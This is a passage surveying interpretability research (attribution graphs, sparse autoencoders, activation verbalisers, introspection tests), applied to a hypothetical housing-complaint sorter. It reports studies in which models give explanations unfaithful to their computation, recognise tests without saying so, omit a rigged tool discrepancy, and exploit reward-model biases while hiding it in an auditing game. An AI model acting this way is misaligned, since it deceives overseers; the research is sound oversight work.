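The wrong answers, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", came largely from attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the phrase whether or not it is negated. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention from a middle or late layer onwards, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. A sorter might also compute that the repair failed and still be influenced by the word "fix" in a later layer. The explanation "'didn't' negates the repair" would then describe a step that took place but omit a later one that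 counteracted it. The study covers only explicit negation, so it doesn't show what happens with "He left without touching the boiler". *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces negation in that older model to a small, consistent set of attention heads.

Processes also compete when a model chooses a pronoun. For *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote texts in which three rules give three different answers. In one text, a technician referred to as "they" has had a bad day, and a customer referred to as "she" has slept well. The model then has to complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." It should choose "they", but repeating the latest pronoun gives "she", and following the stereotype of a technician gives "he". In each of six models, the researchers found directions in the activations corresponding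 to each rule. When they copied the values along these directions from another text, the answer changed in line with the rule in 60% to 100% of cases at the best layer.

Trinley and colleagues also predicted the answers of ten models from a weighted mixture of the three rules. The predicted and actual probabilities had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. They describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, which seems too generous because fewer rules fit about as well. For the smaller Llama model, all three rules together scored 0.970, the two shortcuts without the correct rule scored 0.974, and the correct rule alone scored 0.949.

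Switching off attention heads gave clearer results for some models. Removing 11 heads that copy the right person's pronoun lowered the smallest OLMo model's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. The same test lowered the smaller Llama model's accuracy by just 4 points. In a Qwen model, switching off a single head that copies the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

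Dang and colleagues studied plurals in recent Qwen and Llama models, using openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". By copying activations from a version with "Mary and her bike", where "them" is a less likely next word, they identified three sets of attention heads. One set links mentions of the same person, another combines two people into a group, and the third selects the pronoun. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied subject-verb agreement and found that a single attention head in the small model Pythia-1B carries the subject's grammatical number to the point where the model predicts the verb. An office with multilingual mail could adapt the method in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which measures each head's importance in different languages and correlates the results.

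Most of these texts came from templates. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that their texts may not represent how people use pronouns in ordinary writing, and the same concern applies to tenants' letters.

### Splitting activations into features

Patching a whole activation copies everything in it at once. Looking at its individual numbers doesn't help much, because each tends to take part in representing many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the standard form:

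$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here **h** is the activation and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. Each number in **z** is the strength of one feature, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model summarise what the texts have in common. Such labels can be too broad or miss what the feature does to the output. A feature labelled "infants" might really respond to any message from a parent.

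A clear label also doesn't prove that a feature matters. Munigety found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the score gap for its name by about 0.7, but the model still chose the right name in 98% of cases when fifteen were removed at once. More selective features tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56). These results cover one small model and one task, but they are a good reason to test a feature by intervention before using its label in an explanation.

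### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how features affect one another on the way to an output. Anthropic published the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Instead of autoencoders, it uses transcoders, which are trained to imitate the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each token separately. Each transcoder feature takes its input from the activation at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

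Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model whose features people can try to interpret. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts, which were chosen to exclude easy predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs', and fix the attention weights at their original values. The replacement's final output then matches the original's exactly, but it may still compute that output differently.

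The nodes of the graph are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the strength of the source feature and *w* the weight of the connection. The incoming edges add up to the target's input. If a feature for "home without heating" received 1.2 from the negated repair, 0.5 from "heating", −0.2 from "came" and 0.5 from an error node, its input would be 2.0, a quarter of it unexplained.

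A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Smaller graphs are easier to read but less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features still in the graph. For one made-up acronym, it was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. After removing nodes, researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups.

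Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly the graph predicted one feature would influence another with the measured effect, and found a correlation of 0.72. The two models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

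### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the connection or first identified the state. The graph contained both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a path from Dallas to Texas, which combined with "capital" to give Austin.

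When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Neither "Texas" nor "California" appears in the prompt, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state.

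The same approach can trace a fact that isn't stated in the input, which scores for parts of the input can't do. In another case, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, headache and other symptoms, and the model had to choose which further symptom to ask her about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although it wasn't mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. Engineers could likewise look for a feature representing an infant's vulnerability to cold and check whether suppressing it changes "urgent" to "routine".

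In a less clear case, involving a man with symptoms of heart failure, the model produced a question about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it was comparing one diagnosis with another.

### The sum with a carried 1

The addition case allows a direct comparison between the model's explanation and its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

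The graph showed parallel paths. One approximated the sum, with a feature for "near 92". Another dealt only with the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to one for "ends in 5". Together they gave 95. The researchers found no carrying step. The graph for the prompt they used when asking for the explanation contained the same features as the graph for the plain sum.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched 6 + 6.

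The explanation was a good justification for 95, and it was partly right about the cause, since the model does combine 6 and 9. But the process the researchers traced did not include carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, because its training text contains many explanations by people who do carry the 1. The sorter could likewise have learned from housing officers how to explain urgency. One sum can't show how often this happens, and the explanation came from a model that is now two years old.

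### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even in those they captured only a small part of the mechanism. An office that asked for a graph of the tenant's message would therefore probably get no useful answer.

Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. When the researchers gave the model a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why it refused. Messages with many spelling mistakes might cause similar problems. The graph does at least show how much is unexplained, and researchers can still use the original model to test the parts they understand.

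Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "(B)" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found features that respond to the correct option only after further investigation, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. A sorter that chooses between labels listed in its instructions may work similarly, and linking "it" to the heating also depends on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features.

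The graphs also show only active features, but a decision can depend on a feature being inactive. If "didn't" suppresses a feature for "problem solved", that feature won't appear in the graph of the tenant's message. Comparing this graph with the one for the "fixed it" message can reveal the difference, but only if the engineers think to compare them.

A harder objection is that several circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out a task) may fit the same behaviour. Trinley and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) suggesting that large models often implement one task in several distinct circuits. An engineer could find one, show that it works, and miss the others. *RelP* (2025) uses two scores that help detect this. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning it reproduces the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, meaning the rest of the model can't. (Anthropic's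 completeness score is a different measure.) Munigety's fifteen name features would fail the second test, since the model did almost as well without them. If a circuit passes only the first test, the office can say it is sufficient for the label, but not that the label depended on it.

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding one takes considerable time and effort. Training the transcoder is also expensive, though the same transcoder can be used for every later prompt. The office could hardly analyse a graph for each of 1,000 messages a month, but it could do so for a few disputed ones. Or it could have engineers use automated patching to test one claim, such as how the model handles negation, on many messages.

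### What a tenant or an officer can use

Neither the tenant nor the officer has any use for the graph itself. The neighbour who wants to know what would have changed his label doesn't need one either, because editing his message and running it again answers that question more directly. Tracing is useful when an explanation claims that the sorter understood something, and the result can be short:

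For messages about repairs, the system takes into account whether the heating still works. Engineers took its internal record of broken heating from messages that mention no repair visit and inserted it into the system's processing of 50 messages about completed repairs. The label changed to "urgent" in 46 of them. When they inserted records from unrelated messages instead, the label changed in 2. The engineers have not established how the system takes a baby into account.

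The numbers are illustrative, but the statement includes a comparison and describes what the engineers did and what remains unknown. It covers a type of message, so it can't establish what happened in one tenant's case unless the engineers also test that tenant's message.

The office should be more careful with negative claims. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important parts of a computation, so finding no problem is only modest evidence that there isn't one. If engineers find no path from the tenant's name to the label, the office can't conclude that the name had no effect, but it can test this by changing the name and running the message again.

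## Translating internal states into sentences

An engineer needs a long time to read an attribution graph, and the officer can't use one at all. Both would do better with a tool that turned the activation at the end of the tenant's message into a sentence such as "a heating visit failed and a baby is cold". One such tool is an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to write text about another model's activations.

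Verbalisers are attractive because nobody has to trust the sorter's own account. When the officer asks the sorter for its reasons, it can reread the whole message and infer a good answer. A verbaliser usually gets a single activation, from one token at one layer, and never sees the message. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, speculate that this leaves it less room for inference. A verbaliser can still guess, because it is a full language model, often built from a copy of the model it describes.

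### Activation oracles

One kind of verbaliser answers questions. The engineer supplies an activation and asks, for instance, "Is the heating working?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations they can already answer questions about. They often start a conversation with an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and record activations from later in the conversation. They then pair each activation with a question about the assistant's behaviour and the answer that follows from the instruction. Researchers first train some oracles on a simpler task, reproducing up to 50 tokens that came just before the activation.

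However, an oracle's answer can come from the question rather than the activation. For example, the likely answer to "Does the system treat the baby as being at risk?" is yes, so an oracle could output "yes" without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, given a question about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up rationale about a memorable brand name. The researchers used a minimal training recipe with one narrow dataset, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

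*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a further problem found by Li and colleagues. A verbaliser's descriptions often reflect its own knowledge rather than the other model's. An oracle asked why the cold matters could answer "because infants lose heat quickly" even if the sorter had never learned that.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted descriptions that nobody had to prompt with a question. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description, *AV* the verbaliser and *AR* the reconstructor, training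 minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the error depends only on the angle θ between the original and the reconstruction, and equals 2(1 − cos θ). The loss is therefore low for any description from which the reconstructor can recover the right direction, even if the description isn't readable English. The loss doesn't compare the description with the message or with the activation's later effects in the model.

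The verbaliser writes in English because of how its training starts. Plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from them. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller, and a penalty limits how far its style drifts from the original.

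They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. They did this for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and released versions for four open models. The second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors for one of the open models, Gemma 3 27B.

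### What the audits found

The descriptions have helped to explain some odd behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

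In another test, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of the transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model never mentioned the possibility of a test in its own text. The method also missed cases, because on a test involving blackmail it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model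 mentioned that possibility.

The most demanding trial was an auditing game in which an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about biases in the systems that score models' answers during training, then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to any training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably. The advantage disappeared when agents could search the text that contained the invented documents, because they could find the documents quickly by search alone.

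This result is harder to interpret as evidence about activations because the verbaliser started as a copy of the trained model, so its own parameters already held some knowledge of the invented documents. This matters to an office that wants to know what one activation contained, though not to an auditor who only wants a lead.

### False statements about the input

The descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. Those for the opening of a couplet about a carrot, for example, mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that didn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalisers produce false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training.

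Haiku 4.5 checked the claims in Opus 4.6's descriptions against the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and the false ones were usually at least related to the topic. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

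If a description of the tenant's message mentions a boiler and a grandmother, the officer can compare it with the message and see that it is wrong. She cannot check "the infant's exposure is what makes this urgent" this way, because it is a claim about the sorter's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors only for claims about the input, and they advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. Anthropic was less careful in the headline of its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which read "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

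### Picking out an activation without describing it

Within six months, two papers argued that the problem is more fundamental than occasional errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation and characterising it. A description identifies an activation if it has enough detail to tell it apart from others, and characterises it if it explains what the activation does in the model.

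For the tenant's message, a verbaliser might write: "Failed heating visit, cold baby, January; the baby's vulnerability is driving the priority." The first half identifies the activation and the second half characterises it, but that characterisation is false for the sorter that reacts to failed visits. The first half may already give the reconstructor all the information it needs. If so, deleting the second half does not increase the error, and replacing it with "the tenant's tone is driving the priority" changes the error only as much as the new words change the reconstruction, because the loss does not measure whether the clause is true.

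This is an argument about the loss, and Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments. Chalnev, who developed a similar system independently, provides some evidence for it. According to Denamganaï, the descriptions from Chalnev's system picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes, which have the advantage of training on one question fixed in advance, classified those activations better than the system did. The activations therefore contained information that the descriptions left out or got wrong. Chalnev concluded that the 95.7% figure mostly showed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

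Denamganaï tested the distinction directly on the released system for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the verbaliser's description with eight rival accounts. The reconstructor turned all nine into activations, and the account whose activation was closest to the real one won. This test favours the system, because a human reader never sees the real activation.

| Rival accounts | Share of comparisons won by the original description |
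|---|---|
| Descriptions of other conversations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one claim falsified | 60.2% |
| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would give 50%. The middle figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than guessing. In one rival, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright".

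Changing one token to make a claim false has little effect on the error because of the direction in which it moves the reconstruction. The reconstruction already differs from the real activation by about 22 degrees. The change moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grows by only 0.06 degrees. This raises the loss from roughly 0.1456 to 0.1464, whereas substituting the description of another conversation raises it to about 0.61. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, far more than the false claim did.

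The 60.2% may understate what the descriptions convey. Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many such claims are false. When the original claim was false, the test replaced one false claim with another, so there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from either. The experiment also covers only one small model, and only claims that can be checked against the conversation. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for claims about the model's processing.

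However, another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, Zhang and Turner began training a system with deliberately bad guesses, such as claiming that a recipe was about dogs. According to Denamganaï, the system ended with a fraction of variance explained of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained on sensible summaries. A judge model rated 0.7% of the claims from the system started on bad guesses as plausible, against 7.6% for the normal system. Zhang and Turner avoid calling the claims true or false, because nobody knows what the activations encode. But a system can score almost as well as the normal one even when nearly all its claims are implausible, so a good score doesn't establish that a description is accurate.

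### Whether the verbaliser only restates the message

Anyone who read the tenant's message might also write "Failed heating visit, cold baby". An activation carries much information about the preceding text, so a verbaliser could appear to explain the sorter when it had only recovered and summarised some of that text. This is the text-inversion objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quoted the input word for word, though a description is too short to reproduce a long text in full. Anurin, whom Denamganaï cites, concluded that the released systems largely summarise their input.

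Answering the objection requires cases in which the text stays the same but the activation differs. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses three fine-tuned copies of each of four open models. Each copy hints at a different hidden word (moon, ship or snow) without ever stating it. All three copies received identical prompts that contained none of the words. The verbaliser, trained on the original model, named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A system that only restated the prompt would have produced the same text for all three copies.

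Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result by doing arithmetic on activations. They subtracted the activation for one word from the sum of two others, as in king − man + woman, which gave an activation that no text had produced. When they took the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never the subtracted one.

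So a verbaliser can find information that isn't in the prompt, which makes the text-inversion objection too strong as a general claim. But a hidden word is still content, and naming it doesn't explain what the model does with it. These models had also been trained to make one word matter throughout a conversation, and an ordinary sorter's reasons may be harder to detect. In the heating message, the likely reasons are all in the text, so a description that mentions the baby could reflect either the text or the sorter's reasons.

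### What a model is ready to put into words

Part of an activation may never become a sentence at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) approached this by asking which words an activation makes the model likely to produce, now or later. Their method, the J-lens, has no verbaliser. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, set it out, it first estimates how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens:

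$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

*N* rescales the result, and *W<sub>U</sub>* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those the model is poised to verbalise.

Translations of a model's internal states can include steps that don't appear in its answer. Gong and colleagues extended the method from single tokens to phrases and applied it to two puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but the readout contained "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory puzzle. Replacing one concept's representation with another's shifted answers towards the replacement, so the model uses at least some of what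 the method reads.

The list can leave out information in the activation. If part of an activation has no average effect on the final layer, *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* turns it into zero, so the list is the same with or without it. Averaging may also hide an effect that occurs only in unusual contexts. Even when an influence is strong, the list may not contain a word that describes it. In the sorter, the failed visit could raise the score of "urgent" without making any word about visits more likely. The list would then contain "urgent", which the officer already knows.

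Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a related worry about verbalisers, which is that some information may be stored in a form that a model can't express in words. This may happen with a hidden trigger planted in training, even where other methods detect it.

### Checking a sentence about the heating message

Say the verbaliser produces this at the last token before the label: "Heating visit failed, baby cold; the baby's vulnerability makes this urgent." Before the office relies on it, the engineers should work through these checks:

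1. Make sure the verbaliser suits the sorter. It is trained for one layer of one model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that it also works on lightly fine-tuned copies, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model they tried. A heavily retrained sorter may need a new one.
2. Generate several descriptions at several tokens and keep what recurs. Released verbalisers write about 130 tokens per description, so covering a message with 300 tokens of instructions and text takes about 39,000. That is affordable for one dispute but not for every message.
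3. Strike out whatever the message contradicts. Then have another model write the same kind of description from the message alone. Anything that appears in both could have come from reading the text.
4. Separate the clauses that identify the activation from those that characterise it, as Šekrst and Geld recommend, and mark the second kind as untested.
5. Test those clauses by intervention.

For the last step, the engineers edit one clause and have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. If the two reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If they differ, the engineers add the difference Δ to the sorter's real activation, at a chosen strength α:

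$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the carrot couplet, which Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering worked only about half the time. For the sorter that reacts to failed visits, the results might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

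| Edit to the description | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| The baby becomes an adult | 0.87 |
| The failed visit becomes no visit, with the heating still off | 0.41 |
| Random change of the same size | 0.85 |

These numbers would be evidence against the clause about the baby and for the visit, but they wouldn't be conclusive. An edit can fail because the reconstruction is poor or because the relevant step happens at another layer. It can also succeed for the wrong reason, because the added difference carries the content of the edit and the sorter may respond as if someone had written "there was no visit" in the message. Munigety treats any description as a candidate until an intervention changes behaviour in the predicted direction. Here, even if the prediction is confirmed, the result should be compared with the sorter's response to edited messages. The office can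 test the edited messages first, because that requires no access to the activations.

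## Whether a model can observe its own processing

A verbaliser needs somebody to extract the sorter's activations and feed them in, but the sorter can already use them when it writes an explanation. If it used them to report its reasons, the office could get a faithful explanation by asking for one. Researchers call such a report introspection, and they disagree about whether language models can introspect.

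### What would count as introspection

A correct report doesn't prove that a model observed its own processing, because the model can be right by luck or by repeating what it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for introspective awareness. Suppose the sorter reports, "I was processing this as a failed visit."

- Accuracy: the report must be true, so the sorter must in fact have represented a failed visit.
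- Grounding: the report must depend causally on that state. If engineers removed the representation of the failed visit, the report would have to change.
- Internality: the influence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written. A sorter that inferred its concern from its own label "urgent" would fail.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register that it is in the state before it puts the state into words.

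The last criterion is that the model must have a record of its own state before it reports that state. In Lindsey's example of a model that fails this criterion, an experimenter asks the model what it is thinking about and stimulates neurons that favour the word "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulated neurons then supply "love". The report is correct, but the model had no record of its own state until it produced the word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a record.

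Privileged access is a separate requirement that compares the model with an outside observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version, in which the model can reliably recover a fact because its internal states contain it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output text can't. If another model given the same message and label could explain "urgent" just as well, the office would gain nothing by asking the sorter instead.

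Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection either. Every output of a language model depends on its hidden states, but nobody says that a model introspects when it classifies a film review. They want evidence of second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size could be highly accurate without any such representation.

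The office mostly doesn't need to settle whether the sorter represents its own states as states, because an accurate and grounded report would be useful to the officer either way. Privileged access matters more to her, because without it she could ask any competent model instead of the sorter.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) included the comparison with an observer in their experiment. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even or what the second character of its reply would be. The model had to make the prediction without writing out its reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

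Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed with it.

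Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. A model could say whether its next number would be even by computing the number internally and checking it. An outside observer can't do that, so this would count as privileged access. But the model would learn only what it would answer, not why. The sorter might correctly predict that its label for a hypothetical message would begin with "u" without any information about failed visits.

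A model could in principle use self-simulation to tell the neighbour what would have changed his label, but the earlier tests of minimal edits suggest that models are poor at this. The models in Binder and colleagues' study also failed at predictions that depended on long outputs, such as a story.

The 17 points may have another explanation. Llama and GPT-4o were trained on different data and behave differently, so GPT-4o may be badly suited to predicting Llama. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a fairer comparison, with a model that closely resembles the one under test.

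### Grammar and temperature

The study tested knowledge of grammar, so it is directly relevant to explanations such as "'didn't' negates the repair". Researchers can find out what a model has learned about English by asking it whether "He didn't fixed it" is a good sentence, or by comparing the probability it gives that sentence with the probability it gives "He didn't fix it". If a model answers the question by drawing on its own linguistic knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities, quirks included, better than they match a similar model's.

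According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), similarity between models accounted for most of the apparent advantage of self-report. The test becomes less sensitive as the two models get more alike, because even a model with perfect access to its own processing would then have little advantage over the other. It also does not cover models trained to report on themselves. Still, the result gives the office a reason to be careful with grammatical explanations. The sorter may be right that "it" refers to the heating, as most competent models would be, and still not be reporting on its own analysis of the sentence.

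A second case is sampling temperature, a setting in the program that draws each token. The program divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. With the illustrative score gap of 2.0 between "urgent" and "routine", the probability of "urgent" is 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at 2. High temperatures produce more surprising text. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like knowledge of an internal setting.

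Aoki and colleagues report that Song, Lederman and colleagues tested whether a model can tell what temperature it is running at. When they asked the model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it reported a low temperature. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature equally well. This is unsurprising, since the program applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the model's only evidence of the setting is which tokens the program drew, and anyone can read those tokens.

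Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments that seem to test more directly whether a model can observe its own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some examples, and had it predict the group for new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the numbers representing the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better, so a model could succeed at the task without observing its activations. When Singh and colleagues sorted the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, one with no connection to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

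Another experiment asked models how strongly they favoured a stored fact over a contradicting statement in the prompt. The models placed themselves in the right one of three categories 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", managed 48% to 57%. (The source reports discussed earlier escape this objection, because they changed with the cached states while the text stayed the same.)

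Aoki and colleagues tried to remove every cue from the text. They had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave each repetition a score computed from the model's activations. The models were asked to raise the score, which they could do only by changing their internal states. For sentences from film reviews, the activations drifted towards the positive end whether the scores rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or were random. Some settings produced statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent. The experiment tests control of internal states, however, and a model might be able to observe a state that it can't change on demand.

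### Reporting weights learned in training

To explain "urgent", the sorter would have to report how much each fact counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this kind of report by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one type of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher total

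$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is the option's value on attribute *i*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

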